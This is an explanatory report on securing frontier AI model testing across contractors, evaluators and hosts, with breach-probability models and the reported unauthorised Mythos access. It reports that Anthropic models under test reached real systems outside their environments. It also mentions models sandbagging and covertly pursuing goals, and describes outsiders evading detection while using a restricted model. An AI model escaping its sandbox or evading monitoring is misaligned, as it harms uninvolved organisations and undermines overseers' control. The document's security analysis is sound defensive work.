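# Security of AI model testing when outside contractors and partners take part

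## Who handles a model between the laboratory and its users

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Developers let outside organisations use a new model before releasing it, and sometimes when they have no plan to release it. Some of these organisations test the model for dangerous abilities. Others supply the data it learns from, rent out the computers it runs on, or use it early in their own business. The access chain is all the organisations, people and systems between a model's developer and its users through which someone can reach the model. Security can fail anywhere along this chain. An outsider may get hold of the model, or a model under test may get into computers unrelated to the test, and both happened in 2026.

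### The participants and what each holds

The developer starts out with the model's weights, training data, source code and intermediate versions, and it can turn the safeguards on or off. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Training builds some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Other safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them.

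Data contractors find people to write and grade the examples that developers train on. The contractors typically hold logins and task material that reveals what a developer is working on. A vendor environment is a set of computer systems, run by a contractor, through which people can reach a developer's model or data. Contractors also have suppliers, and a 2026 breach shows how long the supply chain can be. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces outsiders' use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a data contractor. It traces Mercor's breach to one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. The LiteLLM breach, in turn, allegedly stemmed from false security credentials from a supplier called Delve. LiteLLM was a fourth party to Anthropic, meaning a supplier's supplier with which Anthropic had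 no contract.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model's capabilities, safety or security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) name four in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much general-purpose work a model can do, AVERI focuses on audits, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. An evaluator usually has a login or key to an unreleased model, often a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. It also has test questions and simulated networks that the developer does not have, and these need protection too, because a developer that has seen the questions could train a model on them.

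Government institutes do similar work with state resources. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

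Many developers store and run their models in data centres owned by cloud hosts. The weights sit on the host's machines, although the host's staff may not be able to read them. Hurel and colleagues treat computing infrastructure as a separate type of access, ranging from server configuration to full hardware and network specifications.

Early-access partners use a model on real work before the public can, or instead of the public. Mozilla, for example, fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities with the help of Mythos, as Tom's Hardware reports. Most partners have a login to a safeguarded model. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some have reduced safeguards so that they can do defensive security work, which puts them in the same position as cyber evaluators.

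### Why developers use outsiders

Developers use outside testers partly because a developer checking its own model may see what it hopes to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as a purpose of outside assessment. Outsiders can bring expertise that developers lack, since few AI companies employ enough virologists or professional hackers, and a government institute can draw on knowledge of national-security threats that no company has. They also widen the range of tests. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that partners offer more diverse environments and scenarios than it could build alone.

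Outside assessors can be more or less independent of the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though the payment never depends on the result, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Britain's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

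The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment, and each puts different things into outside hands.

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests or by examining its methods and reasoning. Sometimes only documents change hands. When OpenAI deliberately trained its open-weight gpt-oss models towards misuse, to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them, it had outsiders review the method and the evidence over several weeks, because few organisations could have repeated the work.
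- Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by other methods, which the assessor chooses. It includes attempts to defeat the safeguards. This usually takes much more hands-on use of the model.
- Supplementation means adding expertise or capacity to the developer's internal testing, for instance by designing a specialised test that the developer then uses itself.

One firm can serve more than one function. The partners that Anthropic describes both build test environments for it and give it independent assessments.

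### How much an evaluator sees, and with which safeguards

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to a model and see only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals. For example, the evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or might train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the values the model computes while producing an answer, the training data and the development records. Hurel and colleagues class access to a model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) as grey-box. OpenAI has given several assessors direct access to raw chains of thought so they could look for cases where a model underperforms on purpose.

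Giving testers more access to a model allows more rigorous testing but exposes more if something goes wrong. A black-box tester can send only a limited number of requests and may misjudge why the model responded as it did. If a white-box tester suffers a break-in, the model itself could be stolen. How much access evaluators need is still disputed.

Reduced-safeguard testing measures what a model can do with some of the public product's protections switched off. It is separate from how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. Someone with black-box access to an unprotected model sees only its answers, but can get answers that the public version would refuse. The protections removed vary between tests. In the tests that Anthropic investigated in July 2026, the models ran without the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" model also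 lacks safety training and answers any request, however harmful. AI Security Institute staff want such a version alongside the one meant for release, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. They reason that a refusal during a test shows only that the safeguard worked that time, not what the model could do for someone who got round it.

### A cyber test from request to report

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of information, the "flag", in a simulated network. The model has to break into another machine to get the flag, and the instructions usually don't specify a method. The format suits automation because a program can check whether the model found the flag.

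Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the routine at one evaluator. A round of pre-release testing involves at least thousands of simulations, with settings that vary between experiments. The simulations cover the model due for release and at least one older or comparable model as a baseline. Turnaround is typically about 48 to 72 hours. Together with this paper, the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute describe most of the path that a pre-release cyber test can take.

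1. The developer asks for a test, and the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. Non-public information starts to move at this point, sometimes including the developer's own test results. The AI Security Institute tries to do much of its work before it takes on the model: it designs the tests and drafts the form of the report in advance, limits information to named lists of staff, and uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

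2. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model, often an early version with reduced safeguards. The weights can stay where they are. What changes hands is a key to an API, the interface through which other software sends the model requests.

3. The evaluator supplies the evaluation environment, that is, the machines, network, tools and instructions within which the model is tested. In one of Irregular's scenarios the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company to reach a production database. Irregular invented the company's name and gave the model addresses inside its own network at which to find the target.

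4. Developer and evaluator fit their parts together. This handover consists of assumptions, and it is easy to overlook. In the tests that Anthropic later investigated, Anthropic wrote a prompt stating that the model was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular's environment did have internet access. Neither company had noticed the mismatch.

5. The model receives control of a machine in the environment and starts to work. From here on it chooses the actions, and a single run may last for hundreds of turns.

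6. The environment produces a transcript of each run, the record of the model's messages and actions, and staff at the evaluator or the developer have to make sense of it. Even 2,000 runs in 72 hours come to about 28 an hour, day and night. People can read only a sample closely at that rate. Software that looks for attacks is of limited help, because attacking is what the model is supposed to be doing.

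7. The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which may use them to decide on safeguards or on the release.

8. The developer clears what the public will see. OpenAI's contracts require its written approval before an assessor publishes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a METR review of part of its August 2026 risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

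Some tests take longer. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, for its lightest, automated tier, and several weeks of testing for its most thorough. Irregular's figure may cover less of the work, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, a schedule of two or three days leaves little time to discover that the two sides have different ideas about the network.

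### A person getting in, a model getting out

These handovers can lead to two different kinds of failure. In one, someone gains access to the model without permission, through a stolen login, a contractor's systems or a copy of the weights, as happened when outsiders used Mythos. The developer loses control of the model, and the intruder can use its capabilities.

A model under test may also act on systems outside the evaluation environment. The harm then falls first on organisations that never agreed to take part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The same partner had built all the evaluations involved.

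Keeping intruders out and keeping a model contained may require different defences. Strict login controls would not have closed the internet connection in Irregular's environment, and Anthropic wrote that its own internal security had played no part in the three incidents it disclosed in July. Even a perfectly sealed test network would not stop an outsider who signs in with a contractor's credentials. Testing with reduced safeguards makes both failures more dangerous, because the model has fewer protections against misuse by an intruder and fewer restraints if it gets out of its environment. Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents.

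### How the chain has grown

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The British institute followed that November, and in its first year it published results on four large language models and ran several tests before release. By the end of 2025 it had tested 30 models, according to Hurel and colleagues, or "over 30", according to AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five in May 2026, and by then NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations.

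The volume of testing has also risen. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In July 2026, it searched 141,006 runs for cases in which a model might have reached the internet.

Outside groups are also gaining earlier and broader access to models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let them assess models during training as well as before launch (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Depending on the assessment, these groups may receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). However, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother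 Jones, 2026) stresses how much of that access OpenAI still controls.

Outside testing has not grown steadily. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them by the end of August. In September the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the British institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

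## Why a longer chain is harder to secure: probability and breach records

A simple probability model shows roughly how fast the risk of a breach grows as evaluators, contractors and hosts join the access chain. The breach rates in the worked examples are illustrative and do not come from data on AI companies.

### The chance that at least one organisation fails

Suppose that n organisations can reach a model, and that each has the same probability p of suffering a breach in a given year. One organisation gets through the year without a breach with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the breaches are independent, so that a breach at one organisation makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. Then all n get through the year with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one of them suffers a breach is

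1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, this comes to 9.6% for five organisations and 33.2% for 20. Multiplying n by p is nearly as accurate for short chains, giving 10% for five. For longer chains it overestimates the risk, because it counts a year with two breaches twice.

When the organisations have different chances of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance for organisation i. The table compares some chains of 20 organisations.

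| The 20 organisations | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| All at 2% | 33.2% |
| 19 at 2%, one perfectly secure | 31.9% |
| All at 1% | 18.2% |
| 19 at 1%, one at 20% | 33.9% |
| 18 at 1%, one perfectly secure, one at 20% | 33.2% |

Improving the weakest organisation greatly reduces the total risk only when that organisation is much worse than the rest. In the chain with one member at 20%, bringing that member to 1% cuts the total from 33.9% to 18.2%, while making one of the others perfectly secure barely changes it. If all 20 are at 2%, perfect security at one of them still leaves the total at 31.9%. The developer then has to improve security at every organisation or use fewer of them. Halving each organisation's risk lowers the total to 18.2%, about the same as the 18.3% from halving the number of organisations.

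A developer may not know how long its chain is, however, because it may have no list of the fourth parties behind its suppliers. If each of five contractors relies on three other firms, the developer deals with five organisations but depends on 20. At a 2% risk each, the total risk rises from 9.6% to 33.2%, provided that a breach at the far end of the chain reaches the model. That apparently happened in the Mercor case, which Tom's Hardware traced back through two further companies. People whose data passes along such chains know even less about them. *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they’ve never heard* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that third-party breaches also complicate investigations and insurance claims.

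### When organisations or checks fail together

Organisations share software, cloud hosts and working habits, so their breaches are not fully independent. If breaches tend to coincide, the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent, but the chance of many at once is higher. If all 20 organisations each had a 2% chance of a breach and always failed together, the chance of at least one breach would be only 2%. When one fault affects several customers or defeats several protections, it is called a common-cause failure.

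If four laboratories each use a separate supplier with a 2% annual risk of a breach, the chance that at least one laboratory is affected in a given year is 7.8%, and the chance that all four are is about one in six million. If they instead share one supplier with the same 2% risk, and a breach there exposes all its customers, the chance of any breach drops to 2%, but the chance that all four are affected rises to 2%. The average number of affected laboratories is 0.08 a year either way. A laboratory that considers only its own risk therefore has no reason to avoid sharing, but a government worried about losing control of several models at once has a strong reason to discourage it. AI developers do share suppliers; Irregular, for instance, tests models for several of them. They may also share one without knowing it, when two seemingly separate contractors depend on the same fourth party.

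A shared supplier can be better if it spends its larger income on security, or if it keeps its customers' systems separate so a breach reaches only one of them. The 2% figure for both arrangements is an assumption, and the comparison changes if sharing makes the supplier safer or less safe.

Common causes also weaken protections that seem to back each other up. If two independent checks each miss 10% of faults, together they miss only 1%, because a fault has to get past both. But if both checks rest on the same false assumption, they miss the same faults, and together they still miss 10%. Even if the shared assumption accounts for only a fifth of what each check misses, and the rest is independent, the pair misses about 2.7% of faults, well over twice the rate for independent checks.

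When a developer hands a test over to an evaluator, the developer might review the prompt and the evaluator the network. If both assume the network is cut off from the internet, the second review does nothing to check that assumption. Repeating the test doesn't help much either, because thousands of runs in one evaluation environment share its settings, and a mistaken internet connection in one run is likely to be there in the others.

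### Who pays for a supplier's failure

The model so far treats p as fixed. In practice, each organisation decides how much to spend on lowering it, and a supplier does not bear the full cost of its own failure. Suppose a contractor could cut its yearly risk of a breach from 2% to 1% by spending $100,000 a year. If a breach would cost the contractor $2 million, the improvement saves it an average of $20,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. If the same breach would also cost the developer $50 million, the improvement is worth $520,000 a year to the two together.

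Economists have studied a related problem with public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys no matter who pays for them. In the usual theory, the amount of the good is the sum of what each member contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest.

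Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the reliability and security of computer systems. In his model, party i chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and gains vᵢ if the system works. P is the probability that it works. With two parties and the weakest-link rule, party i can expect

P(min(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Any effort above the other party's level costs money without improving security. So at best, both parties settle at the level that suits the one with the lower ratio of benefit to cost. They may settle below it, because when both choose at the same time, neither gains by raising its effort alone.

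An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the lower of the two parties' efforts, and each unit of effort costs the party making it 1. A working system is worth 100 to the developer and 5 to its contractor. The developer would like both to put in an effort of 4.6, at which the system fails 1% of the time. The contractor stops at 1.6, where the system fails 20% of the time, and the developer's best choice is to match it. Their combined payoff is highest when each puts in about 4.0, which gives a failure rate of 1.9%. Moving to that level would leave the contractor about 1.4 worse off and the developer about 15.7 better off, so the developer could pay the contractor to make the change and keep most of its gain.

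Such a payment works only if the developer can tell what it is buying, and a supplier usually knows its own costs better than its customer does. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link group whose members each know only their own costs. They found that even the best equilibrium (a state in which no member gains by acting differently alone) is inefficient.

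In Varian's model, adding parties weakens security only if the parties differ. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort burdensome or benefits little from it, and that member's effort sets the level for everyone. If the parties are identical, their number makes no difference, and each chooses the effort that is best for the whole group.

Hirshleifer found that free riding, in which members rely on the efforts of others, causes a considerably milder shortfall under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and a worse one under the best-shot rule. Someone who slackens in a weakest-link group lowers their own protection too. The results of Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly agreed with this ordering. The difficulty in an access chain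 comes more from unequal stakes. If outsiders reach a restricted model through a data contractor's systems, the contractor may lose a customer, while the developer loses control of the model.

Free riding in the ordinary sense is more likely where one good effort is enough for everybody. Checking that a test network is closed may be such a case, because either the developer or the evaluator could do it. In Varian's best-shot case, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort. If the developer and the evaluator each expect the other to do the check, neither does it.

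The access chain doesn't fit any of these rules exactly. In the table above, improving a strong member still lowers the total risk a little, which could not happen under a pure weakest-link rule. But Varian's results are still useful for thinking about remedies. He shows that in the weakest-link case, strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure however careful it was, does not in general produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule can produce it, because a party pays only if its effort fell below a set standard of care. To use such a rule, a developer needs a written standard and a way to check whether the supplier met it.

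### What the breach records count

It is hard to estimate p from breach records because they list organisations that suffered breaches and leave out the many that did not. The records do give an idea of how often breaches involve suppliers.

The American telecommunications company Verizon has long published an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors. Third parties had some involvement in 48% of these breaches. The share was 30% in the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and roughly 15% in the 2024 edition, the first to track it. The newest incidents in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the AI testing incidents of 2026.

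Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, and potential exposure is not enough. "Third-party involvement" is a much broader term. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* sets out the three kinds of case that the report distinguishes:

- A supplier's software gives attackers a way into the customer's own systems, for example through a vulnerability in the product. TechTarget's example is SolarWinds, a maker of network management software.
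- Attackers get into a supplier that stores the customer's data, as in the attacks on customers of the data company Snowflake.
- Attackers get into a supplier and move on through its connection to the customer, as at the retailer Target in 2013.

All three have counterparts in the access chain: software such as LiteLLM's; data contractors and cloud hosts; and evaluators with a login. However, the chain formula describes break-ins at suppliers, and the 48% can also include cases where no supplier was broken into but a customer was slow to fix a flaw in a product it runs itself. The figure therefore overstates how often such break-ins occur.

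The direction of the trend in third-party breaches is more believable than its size. Verizon connects the increase with organisations' growing reliance on outside services and software, as the model would predict. But a rise from 15% to 48% of breaches means that third-party breaches went from about 0.18 to about 0.92 for each breach that did not involve a third party. That is a fivefold increase in two editions, and few companies can have acquired five times as many suppliers in that time. Attackers may have turned towards suppliers and their products. The data have also changed, with confirmed breaches rising from 12,195 to over 22,000 between the last two editions, and Verizon warns that contributors "come and go".

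The 48% does not obviously apply to AI laboratories. The share ranges from 32% in healthcare to 68% in retail, and Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons. Counting victims instead of breaches gives another figure. *Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Kroll that third-party breaches affected 69% of breach victims over the past year. One breach at a large supplier can have very many victims, so the third-party share of victims may well be higher than the third-party share of breaches.

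Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half the findings. These figures are consistent with the argument that suppliers spend too little on protecting others, but the summary gives no equivalent figures for the customers' own accounts.

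### A heating contractor and 110 million customers

The Target breach shows how a small supplier's security can affect a large company. In November and December 2013, thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million Target customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's chief financial officer told a House committee that the thieves used a supplier's stolen login and password, according to MPR News' *Target hackers breached account security via Penn. heating contractor* (2014). The supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania heating and refrigeration firm.

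Fazio said that its data connection with Target served only electronic billing, contract submission and project management, and that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's cooling systems (statement reproduced in Dissent, 2014, *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*). None of those three uses involved payment cards, yet the attackers planted software that stole 40 million card numbers.

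The Senate investigators found that Fazio had not followed commonly accepted security practices and that Target had ignored warnings that intruders were installing malicious software, according to MPR News' *Target missed data breach warnings* (2014). Healthcare Law Insights' *Business associates first step in a breach kill chain* (2014) also says Target probably missed several chances to stop the attack after it began at the supplier. The breach at Fazio was therefore not enough on its own to cause the loss.

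### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every breach as equally serious, although the parties have very different levels of access. Splitting p into the chance b that a supplier suffers a breach and the chance r that the breach then gives access to the model corrects for this. Suppose b is 2% for all 20 suppliers, and that five have direct access to the model (r = 100%) while the other 15 handle matters such as billing (r = 5%). The chance that someone reaches the model through at least one supplier is then about 11%, compared with a 33.2% chance that at least one supplier is breached.

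A developer can lower r without waiting for the supplier to improve, by giving each supplier only the access its task needs. TechTarget quotes the DBIR as tracing many third-party incidents to insecure logins or excessive permissions, which suggests that customers often have some control over the outcome. But r is easy to underestimate. For example, r would have seemed very low for a heating contractor's billing connection.

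The formula also treats breaches as accidents, but attackers choose their targets. If the figures in the earlier chain (19 members at 1% and one at 20%) are the chances that an attack on each member succeeds, an attacker who picks a member at random succeeds 1.95% of the time, while one who can identify the weakest member succeeds 20% of the time. Improving any of the 19 strong members does not reduce the second attacker's chance of success, so Varian's weakest-link rule describes this case better than the chain formula does. A model that searches a test network for a way to its target poses a similar problem, since one open route can matter more than how well all the others are secured.

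How hard attackers try depends on what they stand to gain. Varian added an attacker to his model and found that the attacker gives up if its costs are higher relative to what it could gain than the defender's costs are relative to what it protects. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying. Access to an unreleased frontier model is worth a lot to an attacker, and one break-in at a supplier with four laboratories as customers may give access to four such models. That supplier's risk is then probably higher than that of a supplier with one customer, so the earlier comparison, which put both at 2%, makes sharing look safer than it is.

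## Outsiders who reached a restricted model through a contractor

In April 2026, a small group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public. They appear to have combined a worker's access at one contractor with information from a breach at another. Most of the public account comes from one anonymous person who spoke to Bloomberg, and Anthropic has confirmed only a small part of it.

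### Two weeks in April

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use it to look for weaknesses in their own software. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company feared that the model could help attackers before software makers had tried it on their own products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) names eight large companies that received a preview, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and reports about 40 other recipients. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency and CAISI had access.

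People outside the programme had reason to expect a new model. Anthropic had earlier left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which led Fortune to break the news that the model existed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* contains longer passages from the report. Members of the forum, a channel on the chat service Discord, look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public websites for details developers have left there.

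Bloomberg's source had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for a company that Bloomberg did not name, and that work gave the person permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The person said that the group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models, and that a breach at Mercor had revealed details of that format. The group then built simple websites with the model and avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. The person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

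### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor environment. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not name the vendor or explain how the reported access happened.

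Strictly, Anthropic confirmed only an investigation, not a break-in. But it did not deny the report, and it would have had good reason to announce that nobody had got in if its records had shown this. Its assurance that the activity had not spread further depends on how much its monitoring could detect, and the investigation had only just begun.

Besides the person's account, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The demonstration is good evidence that someone in the group could use the model that day, but weaker evidence of how or when they got in. Dated screenshots could support the claim about 7 April. In Bloomberg's published text, only the person's word supports the claims about harmless use and other unreleased models. This person feared reprisal and had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless. The admission about contract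 work is easier to believe, because it could only get the person into trouble.

Dozens of articles followed, but most repeat Bloomberg's report and add Anthropic's statement, so they do not corroborate the report. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor has published the records that could establish the cause. Those records would show which account sent requests to Mythos, what that account had permission to open, and where the requests came from.

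A press report like this can show that a type of failure is possible, but not how common it is. This case became public because a member of the group talked to a reporter, and intruders who keep quiet would not appear in the news. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. A foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a group of hobbyists, but the hobbyists had a member with contractor access, and none of the reporting shows that a foreign state had such access.

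Nothing in the reporting suggests that the group copied the weights. A letter published by the Office of Representative Latta, a member of the US Congress, describes the case as reported access and "not model-weight theft". This limits the damage considerably, because Anthropic can end someone's use of a model by closing an account but could not recall a stolen copy.

### The worker's own access or a stolen login

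Accounts differ on whether the group misused a contractor worker's legitimate access or used a stolen login. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, the worker used their own access. Tom's Hardware likewise describes a worker who got in and then gave others access to the model. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder write that the group used the worker's credentials, which could mean that several people signed in as one. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to "compromised contractor credentials", a phrase that usually implies theft. Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Microsoft* attributes the access to shared contractor accounts and API keys.

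PointGuard AI and Rankiteo show no sign of having their own source, so the version closest to Bloomberg's text deserves the most weight. The differences between the versions matter because they affect which protection is needed.

| How the group got in | Who describes it this way | Protection that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The worker used access held for other work | Slashdot's extracts from Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware | Separate permission for each model, and expiry when the work ends |
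| Several people used the worker's login | Possibly SiliconANGLE and The Decoder | Individual accounts tied to one person |
| The contractor's staff shared accounts and keys | Rankiteo | Individual accounts tied to one person |
| Someone stole a login | PointGuard AI | A second proof of identity besides the password |

More than one version may be partly true. For example, the worker could have used a valid login to find the model, then shared that login with the rest of the group. Requiring a second proof of identity would have done little to prevent this, since the worker could have supplied that too.

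### How the breach at Mercor came about

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on the LiteLLM software. According to The Record, LiteLLM had confirmed a hack of its systems the week before and was investigating a suspected supply-chain attack. The involvement of a fourth party is much better established than anything about the Mythos access, because both Mercor and LiteLLM acknowledged it. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists Mercor as the first victim of the campaign to come forward officially.

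The attack may have begun one supplier further back. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces it to Trivy, a program that checks other software for vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP reportedly compromised Trivy in late March, obtained the key for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, and released two malicious ones. These contained code for stealing passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

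Tom's Hardware instead blames the false security credentials from Delve. The two explanations may be compatible. If the credentials were certificates of good security practice, false ones could have hidden a weakness from LiteLLM's customers but would not have let an attacker in. The Trivy explanation describes a way in, though it comes from a minor source.

LiteLLM is also open-source, which makes it harder for a developer to track as a fourth party. A contractor's engineer can install such software without a purchase or a contract, so it may not appear on the contractor's list of suppliers, let alone the developer's.

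How much the attackers took from Mercor is uncertain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor did not immediately answer The Record's questions, and Arghire noted in SecurityWeek that the company had not confirmed the claim. He also mentions a reported partnership between TeamPCP and Lapsus$ to make money from the stolen data, which would explain why accounts of the breach name both groups. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside forensics experts. Fortune described as unconfirmed the reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked. Meta nevertheless paused its contracts with Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware, though a cautious customer might do that before knowing what had leaked.

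### How one contractor's breach weakened another's protection

Only Bloomberg's source connects the Mercor data with Mythos, but the claim is plausible. A data contractor needs the addresses of the developer's models its workers use, so its files might well contain those of earlier models. The timing also fits, since Mercor's breach became public on about 31 March, a week before the group reportedly reached Mythos.

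Suppose an outsider needs two things to use a restricted model: its address and a login that it accepts. If, for illustration, the outsider has a 10% chance of finding the address and an independent 5% chance of having a login, the chance of having both is 0.5%. If a leak at one contractor makes the address easy to guess, the 10% rises to nearly 100%, and the chance of having both rises to nearly 5%. The risk is then about ten times as high, although the contractor that issued the login has changed nothing and may not even know that the first contractor exists.

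The Mercor breach probably made the access easier or faster, but it is unclear whether the group could have managed without it. On Bloomberg's account, the address would have been little use without the worker's access, and the group was already collecting details from public websites and might have worked out the address anyway. If that account is right, Tom's Hardware overstates the connection when it writes that Anthropic was breached because of the breach at Mercor.

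### Protections that seem to have been missing

The outsiders did not need much skill. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". If the account is right, several common protections were missing or failed.

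A hard-to-guess address would have slowed the group down, but a developer's security should not depend on outsiders not knowing the address. Every partner and tester has to know it, so with around 50 organisations in the programme it could hardly have stayed secret for long.

A separate permission for each model should have stopped the group. The fact that they guessed the address suggests that this control was missing, because someone whom Anthropic had assigned to evaluate Mythos would have received the address. The worker's login was apparently meant for other models but opened this one as well. The claim about other unreleased models, if true, would also suggest that the control was missing. Alternatively, the control may have existed, and someone may have given the contractor's accounts permission for Mythos by mistake.

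Bloomberg mentions contractor access for only one member of the group, yet a handful of people used the model. They may have shared a login, or the worker may have run the model for them. Individual accounts, each tied to its owner's computer, would have made it harder for a whole group to use one person's access. Technical controls can do little to stop an authorised person from typing in a friend's requests, but a record of who used the model, and for what, gives that person a reason to refuse.

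It is unclear whether the person's access should already have expired. Bloomberg wrote that the person had "performed contract work" for the company, which could describe a job that was over, while The Next Web described someone currently employed at a contractor. Automatic expiry would have closed the account before Mythos existed as a product if the work had ended, but would have made no difference if it was continuing. Expiry might also have helped against the theft of access keys through a malicious update, since keys that work for only a few hours are much less useful to a thief.

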